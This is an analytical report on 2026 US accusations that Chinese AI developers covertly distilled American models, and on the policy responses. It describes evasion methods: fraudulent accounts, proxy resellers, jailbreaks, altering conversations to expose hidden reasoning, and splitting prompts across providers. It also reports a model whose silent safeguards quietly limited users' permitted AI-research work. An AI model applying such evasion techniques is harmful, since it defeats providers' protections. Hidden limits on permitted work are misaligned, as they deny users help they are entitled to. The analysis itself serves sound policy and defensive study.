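American AI companies have long forbidden customers to train competing models on their models' answers. For years the rule mainly worried academics and small developers. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, recalls in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the companies took no action against smaller developers who broke it.

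By late July 2026, the Treasury Secretary, the US Trade Representative and an under secretary of state had all accused Chinese companies of using distillation to steal intellectual property, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). American developers had made the accusation first, and nearly all the published numbers still come from them.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's capabilities to improve their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It says the developers got around this with false accounts and proxy services that resell access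 to American models.

| Company | Exchanges | Share of the total | What the company was after, according to Anthropic | How Anthropic says it identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Under 1 percent | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions | Request data led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About a fifth | Multi-step tasks, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Request data matched senior employees' public profiles |
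| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Nearly four fifths | Coding and the use of software tools | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still under way. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic wrote that it was making "the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it published only totals, descriptions and one prompt that approximates the real ones. It gave no dates for MiniMax's campaign, so nobody else can compare the traffic with MiniMax's releases. Anthropic shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It had good reasons not to publish them, since they could expose customers' data and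 help the next distiller avoid detection.

Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it has long supported export controls on chips. In the same post, it argued that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are, because observers credit Chinese ingenuity for progress that came from American models. This argument gave trade officials a reason to care about what had been a breach of a company's terms.

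These interests are a reason for caution, but Anthropic's account is fairly credible on the narrow point that people at the three companies used Claude heavily under false identities. The account is specific, and Anthropic could see the traffic. Two people in China who do not share Anthropic's interests also lend it some support. CNAS cites a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm in an interview that the practice is widespread, and a researcher at Fudan University who urged Chinese AI companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts". Neither statement supports Anthropic's particular figures.

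### What 16 million exchanges can show

How much text the companies collected depends on the length of the exchanges as well as their number. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens, mostly from MiniMax's exchanges. If the exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, the total would be only 16 billion. Lambert's range is probably closer because coding sessions tend to be long, but only Anthropic has the data to check it.

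Lambert thinks a few hundred billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model in the later stages of training. The Allen Institute used 20 billion tokens of example answers to refine its own Olmo 3 model. But Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges a small experiment, probably by a small team, with a negligible effect on the company's next model. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the traffic, although it is the best known of the three companies and comes first in Anthropic's post.

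The count also does not show what the companies did with the answers. Interconnects describes cases in which training on a stronger model's answers unexpectedly made the student model worse, so a careful developer would test such data and might discard much of it. Some of the traffic may not have been for training. US agencies later said that MiniMax's staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for ordinary software work, which would break Anthropic's rules without teaching MiniMax's model anything. Anthropic answers that the prompts were repetitive and narrowly focused, unlike normal use. This argument is persuasive for the traffic that fits that description.

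According to CNAS, measuring the effect of distillation properly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outside analysts have neither the model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Anthropic's claim that large-scale distillation "requires access to advanced chips" is only partly right. A Chinese company can now rent 757 H100s abroad without a licence, and these could train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 once on 400 billion tokens, Lambert's highest estimate, in about three and a half days.

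### OpenAI's memorandum and Google's report

On 12 February, eleven days before Anthropic's post, OpenAI sent a memorandum to the House select committee on China accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American developers, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said it had detected new, disguised methods of getting past its defences. It had been raising the matter privately since shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

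OpenAI made the memorandum public, as the Washington think tank FDD notes in *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). Outsiders can therefore read the accusation, but to test it they would need OpenAI's own records of who used its models and how. OpenAI also competes directly with DeepSeek, whose cheap open models could push down OpenAI's prices.

Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models. It didn't name those responsible, so its report is better evidence that someone is trying to distill American models than that Chinese companies are doing it.

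The three American companies' reports support one another to some extent, since each company monitors its own servers. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that by early April the companies were sharing information on distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Agreement between their later reports should therefore count for less.

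### The White House memorandum

In a memorandum to federal departments on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, adopted the charge on the government's behalf. He wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly in China, as quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. According to a longer quotation in Asia Times, he wrote that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaks that exposed proprietary information.

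Kratsios promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate their defences, and explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), President Trump was due in Beijing the following month to seek economic concessions, so the accusation may also have been useful in bargaining.

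It is unclear how much the government knew independently. The State Department named the same three companies as Anthropic, and Kratsios's figure for proxy accounts fits Anthropic's 24,000. Officials may have checked Anthropic's findings against their own intelligence or only repeated them. A Just Security analysis published soon afterwards describes the debate as based so far on "corporate disclosures by the targeted labs" and adds that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular Chinese company's work. Its author wants sanctions on these companies and so had no motive to play down the evidence.

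### Fable and Kimi K3

In mid-July Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that came close to the best American models on several tests. On 22 July Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model". He said Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation that let it switch quickly between means of access to avoid detection. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of public policy thanked Kratsios and called such distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage".

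Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, points out that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into K3. Anthropic could not have seen an internal platform directly from its own servers. The claim about one may have come from American intelligence, but someone could also have inferred it from traffic that kept changing routes.

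Sceptics focused on the short gap between Fable's public release on 1 July and K3's release on 15 July. A Moonshot employee joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, as quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Braden Hancock, co-founder of the American company Snorkel AI, also said there had not been time to collect that much data, train a model and release it.

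Both left out Fable's first release, in the three days before the Commerce Department's June order. Moonshot could have collected answers then and had nearly five weeks to use them. It also did not need to train the whole of K3 on them. Even if K3 used all 2.8 trillion parameters for every token, 757 H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed could train it once on 10 billion tokens of Fable's answers in about six and a half days. The timing makes it very unlikely that most of K3's ability came from Fable, but Moonshot could have added Fable's answers late in training.

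Because Moonshot released K3's weights, outsiders could at least examine the model. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested how K3 identifies itself. In one version of the test, the researcher writes the first words of the model's reply and lets it continue. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that K3 then sometimes gave the technical names, including dates, of particular Claude versions, which real Claude models never give for themselves.

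This is the best public evidence against Moonshot that does not depend on Anthropic's or the government's word. It suggests that K3's training data included a good deal of text from Claude, labelled with the version that wrote it. That text could have come from Moonshot's records of its own queries or from transcripts that other people posted online. The South Korean site Whytimes reports that Greenblatt said the results were not definitive proof of distillation, and that K3 never called itself Fable or Mythos. The results therefore fit Anthropic's February charge about older Claude models better than they fit Kratsios's charge about Fable.

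The day after Kratsios's post, British and American government testers reported that K3 was well behind other frontier models at hacking. That result is consistent with the charge, because Fable's safeguards would have made it hard for a distiller to collect answers about hacking. OpenAI's Greg Brockman was more cautious than the White House. Asked about recent Chinese models, he said it was too early to tell whether their developers had distilled OpenAI's models.

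### The September advisory

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published the US government's fullest account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused six companies of distilling American models: the three that Anthropic had named, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

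The advisory also lists the American models that particular companies used and the skills they wanted. The agencies repeated the charge that Moonshot had taken "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. They said that StepFun had distilled nine Claude and GPT models to improve its Step 4 model at coding and multi-step tasks, and that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5.

This is more specific than anything the government had published before, but most of the details are assertions that readers can't check. In the entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list models and skills without saying how many exchanges each company made, how investigators traced them, or whether the information came from the American developers or the agencies' own intelligence. The NSA collects foreign communications, so it may well know things that Anthropic doesn't, and it would have reason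 to keep its sources secret.

Some details raise doubts. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, when at least eight of the twelve did not yet exist. Later versions of V3 and R1 could explain some of these, but not OpenAI's GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have misstated the period, but mistakes like this matter when outsiders cannot see the underlying records.

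The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Moonshot could have run it on its own machines without a false account or a proxy. Its inclusion suggests that the agencies counted some ordinary use of American models along with covert use.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data from distillation. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, considers this the sharpest point in the advisory. DeepSeek had never presented the figure as the full cost of V3. It multiplied 2.79 million chip-hours by a rental price of $2 an hour and said that the result excluded earlier research and experiments. The criticism is a fair correction for anyone who took $5.6 million as the cost of building a frontier model, but the agencies gave no estimate of how much distillation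 saved.

Their boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development rather than a supplement. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. It is reasonable to infer that distillation is valuable to the companies, since well-run companies would be unlikely to go to so much trouble otherwise. But the size of a campaign doesn't show how important distillation is relative to everything else they do. Its importance also probably varies between companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that the big technology companies, which include Alibaba, have plenty of their own data and rely on distillation less than independent developers do.

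### What "likely" awareness means

The agencies said the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The addition was significant because a government that knowingly lets a campaign continue is a more natural target for trade measures than a company that breaks a supplier's terms.

The judgement is modest, however. In American intelligence reports, "likely" normally means a probability of about 55 to 80 percent. Knowing about the distillation also falls far short of directing it, and the agencies do not say in this judgement that Beijing ordered, paid for or organised it, or when Beijing found out. Anthropic and OpenAI had made their accusations publicly in February, so any government that followed the news knew of them by September. The judgement would mean much more if the agencies had evidence that officials knew in 2024 or 2025.

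### China's denials and the double standard

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the charge over K3 "entirely unfounded". China's Ministry of Commerce followed with a longer statement, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In its introduction, CSET describes the statement as the Chinese government's first direct response to the K3 accusation. The ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that developers in both countries commonly use distillation. These positions are compatible, but the ministry would hardly need to argue that the practice is common if its denial were convincing.

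The ministry repeated the argument on 9 September, the day after the advisory. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, said the American allegations were groundless and had no legal basis, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a story in the state-run Global Times, adds that the agencies provided no evidence. The ministry provided none either. It could not easily prove that something never happened, but the companies could have answered specific points, such as Anthropic's claim to have traced accounts to their staff.

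The charge of a double standard has more substance. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained their Alpaca and Vicuna models on material from OpenAI's models, as Fudan University points out, and nobody in Washington called it theft. American companies also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines, an American developer, used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the later training of its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. Fudan's other example, the coding company Cursor, is less apt because Cursor built its Composer 2 model by further training Kimi K2.5's open weights, which is not distillation.

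Western researchers make similar points. The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) denies that Chinese developers' practices differ in kind from Western ones. Some experts quoted by Shen called the accusation over K3 reckless and noted that a model's answers are not under copyright. Critics also point out that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors over pirated books. The settlement is embarrassing for a company complaining of theft, but it has no bearing on whether Anthropic identified the accounts correctly.

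These arguments work well against the claim that distillation is itself theft, but neither Anthropic nor Kratsios makes that claim. Both accept distillation as a legitimate method and object to large-scale extraction through hidden identities. Lambert takes a middle position in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. He agrees that some Chinese companies abuse American APIs and thinks stopping them is important, but he dislikes the phrase "distillation attack" because he thinks it will give a bad name to a technique that universities and businesses need.

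The ministry's supporters have not produced a clear case of an American company using false accounts to distill a closed Chinese model, which would be the strongest support for the double-standard argument. Perhaps this is because American companies have little need to do so. Thinking Machines could lawfully learn from Kimi because Moonshot publishes the model's weights, while Moonshot has no comparable way to learn from Claude because Anthropic refuses to sell to it.

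## Proposals to control who may query US models

Anthropic refuses to sell Claude to Moonshot as a matter of company policy. Apart from sanctions, US law seldom requires a developer to turn away a Chinese customer who only wants to send prompts to a model. In 2026, think tanks and members of Congress proposed ways to change the law, or at least to make the companies' own rules harder to evade.

### The companies' own rules

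OpenAI never officially offered its API in China, but for a long time it did little to stop developers there from using it. In June 2024 it warned them that it would block traffic from unsupported places starting on 9 July. The block added a technical barrier to the contract term that listed supported countries, but a developer in Hangzhou could easily get around it by sending requests through a server in Singapore.

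In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from using Claude if they are majority-owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places where it does not sell, including China. The Singapore subsidiary of a Hangzhou company therefore may not use Claude, even if its office, staff and bank are in Singapore. This rule is also a contract term. An API request doesn't show who owns the sender, so Anthropic must rely on customers' answers, its own research and suspicious traffic.

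The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google sold model access to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Google allows such sales in Singapore and Hong Kong but forbids distillation. OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it thinks it can enforce its protections. In June 2026, it suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation.

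Anthropic's stricter rule has not kept distillers out. In June it told the Senate Banking Committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, more than the three companies it accused in February combined. An ownership rule may even push some buyers to use false names, whereas OpenAI at least knew which accounts to suspend.

### Barriers that don't depend on identity

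Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, describes protections that are mostly technical and work even when Anthropic does not know who the customer is. They mainly protect the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, 许 (2026) reports that in Anthropic's test, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on a programming benchmark, while one trained only on summaries of it scored 71.8 percent.

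Anthropic already encrypted the reasoning it returned to API customers. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company now also checks that customers have not altered the conversation preceding that reasoning, because distillers had used such changes to expose it. The check covers new accounts on several models and every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, including accounts on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Classifiers also block extraction attempts. Anthropic cuts the usage limits of accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has charged for many blocked requests.

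Anthropic says early evidence shows a 90 to 99 percent fall in the data that distillers collect, but the quotation in Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) refers more narrowly to "reasoning tokens". Distillers can still collect ordinary answers, and Anthropic can't count extraction it doesn't detect. Even so, a fall of that size would make distilling Claude's reasoning much less worthwhile.

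According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), David Sacks has suggested that defences like these reduce the need for government action. Anthropic's account gives a reason to doubt this, because distillers are paying customers and Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by refusing them. A provider that doesn't block distillers keeps their business, and distillers whom Anthropic blocks can switch to that provider.

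### Identity checks modelled on banking

Banks must identify their customers and the owners of corporate customers, and watch for transactions that do not fit a customer's business. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed similar "know your customer" checks for sellers of computing power in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). The Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 proposal would have required American cloud providers to run such checks.

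Current proposals for API customers are less strict. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calls on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to explore minimum standards for access controls and monitoring. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) wants NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to develop best practices, which could include verifying business customers.

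NIST can publish standards but can't force companies to follow them, so compulsory checks would need another legal basis. The executive order behind the 2024 proposal probably wouldn't provide one, because it concerned services on which customers can run software they choose, whereas API customers normally only send prompts to the provider's model.

A provider following the banking model would ask a company at sign-up for its registration papers, the names of its owners and its source of payment, and verify them. Later it would compare the account's traffic with the customer's stated business. If a small translation company in Jakarta began sending thousands of similar programming problems a day, the provider would ask why and perhaps suspend the account.

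Checking only heavy users would spare small customers, but it would miss distillers because they spread their queries across many accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came from about 24,000 accounts, an average of 667 each. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged 1,160 per account. A programmer could send that many requests in a few weeks of ordinary work. To catch distillers, a provider would have to check nearly everyone or first find out which small accounts belong together.

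False identities are a bigger problem. Risky Business, a cybersecurity publication, describes middlemen who forge identity documents for Chinese users and, if that fails, recruit people in low-income countries to pass checks in person. If each verified identity cost a distiller $100, replacing 24,000 accounts would cost $2.4 million. A company training frontier models can afford that, so the checks would mainly slow it down.

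IAPS accepts that companies' own defences are insufficient and argues that the government has to add penalties, because losing an account does a distiller so little harm. Identity checks could make those penalties easier to justify. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that breaking a provider's terms is generally not hacking under American law, but that using false credentials to get around a ban may be. A distiller who forges a passport has a much weaker excuse than one who ignored the terms of service, although American prosecutors may be unable to reach either in China.

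### Licences for listed or Chinese companies

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party proposed a broader restriction in its April 2026 report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*. The government would treat remote access to controlled computing power "or model capability" as equivalent to an export. The committee's specific requests mostly concerned rented chips, but they included the Remote Access Security Act, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) thinks would also let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate APIs.

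BIS would still have to identify a controlled item that the API customer was using. It could create a new control list entry for model weights to replace the one it repealed, or argue that someone who queries Claude is remotely using the advanced chips Claude runs on. That argument would cover most large American models, but it relies on a very broad interpretation of using a chip.

If the licence requirement applied to companies from D:5 countries, a provider would have to identify every business customer's headquarters and ultimate parent at sign-up and watch for later changes of ownership. It would need BIS's permission to serve a Chinese-owned customer. A requirement limited to listed parties would be simpler to follow, since the provider would mainly check customers and their owners against a list.

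IAPS recommends that the government consider putting distillers on the Entity List. CNAS points out that this might not stop an American provider from answering a listed company's requests, because BIS does not treat API access as the supply of a controlled item. CNAS therefore wants the president to declare a national emergency under IEEPA and prohibit American providers from serving designated companies. The president could do this without waiting for Congress or freezing the companies' assets.

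Challengers to an IEEPA order could repeat Legion LegalTech's argument that a model's answers are exempt "informational materials". The argument would be stronger here than it was against the June order. The government could respond that the Treasury has long limited this exemption to material that already exists, while a model generates its answers on request.

Any of these rules would work best on companies that buy openly. The government could fairly easily end OpenAI's sales to a designated company's Singapore subsidiary. It would achieve much less against 25,000 accounts in other people's names, whose users Anthropic already refuses to serve. The rules would help against hidden buyers mainly by giving providers a legal duty to look for them, so providers could no longer simply accept their money.

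### Cloud platforms and resellers

A developer's own checks also miss customers who reach its models through another company. When someone uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share prompts or answers with the model's developer. CNAS notes that Amazon and the other big cloud providers have less reason than the developer to look for distillation, since they can sell access to whichever models are popular. They also offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot.

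Routing services such as OpenRouter, which offer many companies' models through one API, add another intermediary between the developer and the customer. They may send requests under their own credentials, so that the developer sees only the routing service, and they can spread one customer's requests over several providers. OpenRouter lets customers restrict themselves to models whose developers permit distillation, but a distiller can leave that setting off.

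The Atlantic Council proposes "Know Your Vendor" rules and disclosure of who owns every reseller and business customer in the chain. CNAS proposes adding foreign routing services to the Entity List if they have been used for distillation and lack adequate customer checks. The government already has the authority to list them, but these listings would have the same gap in covering API access as any other. Disclosure by American resellers would probably require new legislation, unless developers demanded it in their contracts.

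Under such rules, a reseller would verify its customers at sign-up and keep records that let it trace each request to a customer. It could attach a consistent code to each customer's requests, so the developer could spot suspicious patterns without learning the customer's name. A cloud company would have to do the monitoring itself or change its privacy promises.

Resellers beyond the reach of US enforcement would ignore such rules. CNAS describes Chinese "transfer stations" that exist to resell hidden access to US models. The largest seller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites has recorded more than 50,000 transactions, and another operator lists banned accounts as a business expense. According to Risky Business, students, professors and programmers also pay for these services, so the services could survive without AI developers as customers. A distiller can also run free routing software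 on its own machines, which leaves no intermediary to regulate.

Spyware companies have escaped national controls in a similar way. According to the Atlantic Council, the Israeli company QuaDream set up a subsidiary abroad to reach European customers after Israel restricted its exports. A transfer station can move even more easily because it needs little more than accounts and rented servers. The Atlantic Council suggests tracking the people behind restricted companies as well as the companies' names. This would help with known operators but not with people they hire to open accounts.

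### Sharing warnings between competitors

Transfer stations can hide a customer's identity and location, but the model's provider still sees the prompts. A distiller can avoid notice by splitting its prompts among providers such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, so that each sees only part of the campaign. Developers already share some warnings through the Frontier Model Forum. CNAS wants a faster exchange that includes cloud companies and American routing services. It also wants the NSA to help identify the people behind the accounts.

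Companies are cautious about sharing information because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors and the Stored Communications Act limits what providers may disclose about customers' messages and records. CNAS asks the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for joint guidance on both laws. In 2014 the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, and Congress added an antitrust exemption for it in 2015. It is unclear whether that exemption covers information about distillers, who misuse a commercial service without breaking into a network.

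Sokhansanj, who opposes treating distillation as theft, also supports sharing and suggests a targeted antitrust safe harbour. He noted in July that Congress had extended the existing exemption only to 30 September 2026. Guidance would be quicker than a new law, but it could not change the Stored Communications Act, only clarify exceptions such as the one that lets a provider protect its own rights or property.

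Companies would share account details, network addresses, patterns of use and hashes of suspicious prompts with each other as part of monitoring, but would not have to ask customers for more information at sign-up. A hash is a short code computed from a text, which lets two companies find a matching prompt without showing it to each other. But changing one word normally changes the whole hash, and Anthropic says distillers send many variations of the same prompt. Codes that also match similar texts would catch more distillers, but would also flag more innocent customers. Payment details may be more useful, since Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods.

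The exchange would also need wide membership. CNAS noted in June that xAI did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Interconnects points out that many APIs can do the routine work of cleaning and processing training data, even if one is usually best. A distiller that OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse could therefore do some of its work elsewhere.

If developers share information about flagged users, a start-up wrongly flagged by one developer could lose access to all of them, and some may be its competitors. CNAS would exclude commercially sensitive information and legitimate users' personal details from the exchange, but these limits would not help a company listed by mistake. An antitrust safe harbour should therefore include a way to appeal.

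### Lawful customers and open models

Anthropic's barriers already cause problems for some people who are not distilling. Developers may have to rewrite programs that shorten long conversations or change Claude's tools mid-conversation. Anthropic says its classifiers' false-positive rate is below 0.1 percent. If that is a share of harmless requests, the classifiers would block up to 10,000 of every ten million, and customers might have to pay for the blocked requests.

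Researchers are especially likely to be mistaken for distillers, because testing a model's safety can involve sending thousands of similar prompts, as distillation does. In February Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because distillers had exploited those routes most often, but honest researchers use them too.

Lawful users can react badly to hidden restrictions, as they did in June when Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards that limited its help with AI research without telling the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* says one motive was that Anthropic struggles to tell which customers are breaking its ban on building competing models. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic said that invisible safeguards had let it release the model quickly with very few false positives, but that hiding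 them was "the wrong tradeoff".

Sokhansanj wants CAISI to study how much distillation adds to dangerous capabilities before the government imposes stronger measures. IAPS replies that the potential harm justifies precaution even though the benefit to distillers is uncertain, and CNAS considers the existing evidence sufficient. The case for precaution is good for measures that place little burden on lawful users, such as sharing warnings. It is weaker for identity checks on millions of people, particularly since the best-organised distillers are the most likely to pass them.

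Foreign customers can also avoid the checks by using open-weight models. If an American provider asks a translation company in Jakarta for its ownership records, the company may decide that Kimi K3 is good enough. The provider would then lose a customer without hindering the distiller. CNAS proposes aiming prohibitions at designated companies, which would leave most foreign customers free to buy, although providers would still have to screen them.

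Open models also limit what the checks can protect. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has distilled a skill into an open model, others can distill it from that model without querying an American API. Strict checks therefore make most sense for a provider's newest models, before their skills have spread this way. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within a day suggests that distillers want the newest models most, and lawful customers who need those models are less likely to be satisfied with a free alternative.

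## Blacklisting and sanctions: DeepSeek and Moonshot

The US government can also punish a company after it has distilled a model. The Commerce Department can put the company on the Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may send it, and the Treasury and State Departments can impose financial sanctions. By early December 2026, no department had taken either step against a Chinese company over distillation. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI came closest. Officials approved a listing for DeepSeek but did not publish it, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of action a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3.

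### DeepSeek's unpublished listing

The End-User Review Committee decides which companies go on the Entity List. Its members come from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury. To add a company, a majority must find "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that its activities are contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of being so. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls this a relatively low threshold. The company gets no hearing beforehand. It can ask for removal later, but removal takes a unanimous vote.

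The committee's decision has no legal effect until BIS publishes it. DeepSeek has been waiting for publication since 2025, according to a June 2026 Reuters story in the Malay Mail, *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*. Reuters' sources said the committee had approved listings for DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and other companies, and that more than 100 companies were waiting. They also said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had tried to avoid listing Chinese companies since late 2025 because he feared escalating tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay.

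The committee's reasons for approving DeepSeek are not public. A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations, and that it had tried to get advanced chips illegally through shell companies in South-East Asia. The committee acted before Anthropic published its accusations in February 2026, so distillation was probably not the main reason. However, OpenAI had said publicly in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models.

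Doubts about the evidence of distillation are also unlikely to explain the delay. Officials held back listings even for Chinese companies that had supplied parts of Russian drones recovered in Poland, which is a much more conventional reason for blacklisting a company. China's foreign ministry responded to the Reuters story by repeating its opposition to the Entity List. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) quotes experts who called the delay, if true, a positive signal for relations.

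On 23 November 2026, BIS blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China, and six other companies, all in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. According to Reuters, as cited in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026), these were the first additions since October 2025.

Concern about Beijing apparently delayed even this listing. ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not acting sooner, saying that other departments wanted the listing but "Commerce had the pen". President Trump defended Lutnick as careful not to upset China.

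### The threat to Moonshot

On 22 July 2026, the day the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable, Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations were both possible responses to covert, industrial-scale distillation. His wording did not cover ordinary distillation, which was consistent with the position the White House and Anthropic had taken.

Bessent's department could impose sanctions, but he could not list Moonshot without the committee and Lutnick. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six companies of distillation but announced no penalty. By mid-October, Zhou notes, BIS had listed no Chinese open-weight developer over distillation, and it did not add one in November.

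In November, after travelling to Asia with Trump, Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). He was discussing chips, so he did not withdraw the July threat, but the remark suggests that he was in no hurry to restrict Chinese companies' supplies further.

### What a listing would cut off

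BIS can limit an Entity List entry to certain items or apply it to everything under its jurisdiction. Megaspeed's entry covers "all items subject to the EAR", with a presumption of denial for license applications, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). A similar entry for DeepSeek would cover ordinary American servers, laptops and much commercial software, because EAR99 items are also subject to the EAR. It would apply if DeepSeek were the end user, even if a trader in Hong Kong placed the order.

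DeepSeek already cannot buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence, and the November rule limits what it can rent abroad. It could still lose the chance to buy chips from the tier below. In January 2026, BIS began case-by-case reviews of sales of Nvidia's H200 and some comparable chips to Chinese commercial buyers. A listing with a presumption of denial would override that policy for the listed company.

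The H200 has the same peak computing speed as the H100, so this could be a considerable loss. DeepSeek needed about 2.79 million chip-hours to train V3 on chips of that speed:

2,790,000 ÷ 10,000 = 279 hours

A company with licences for 10,000 H200s could therefore repeat the training in under twelve days, compared with five months on the 757 chips it can rent without a licence. If BIS would have refused the licences anyway, or if Beijing discouraged the purchase, the company would lose nothing here.

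A listing would do little to stop smuggling, because supplying the chips without a licence was already illegal. According to Just Security, a senior American official said in February that the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. A listing can still help honest suppliers, who check customers' names against the list. But DeepSeek is well known, and one of Reuters' sources thought a listing was most useful for little-known companies whose business suppliers may not understand.

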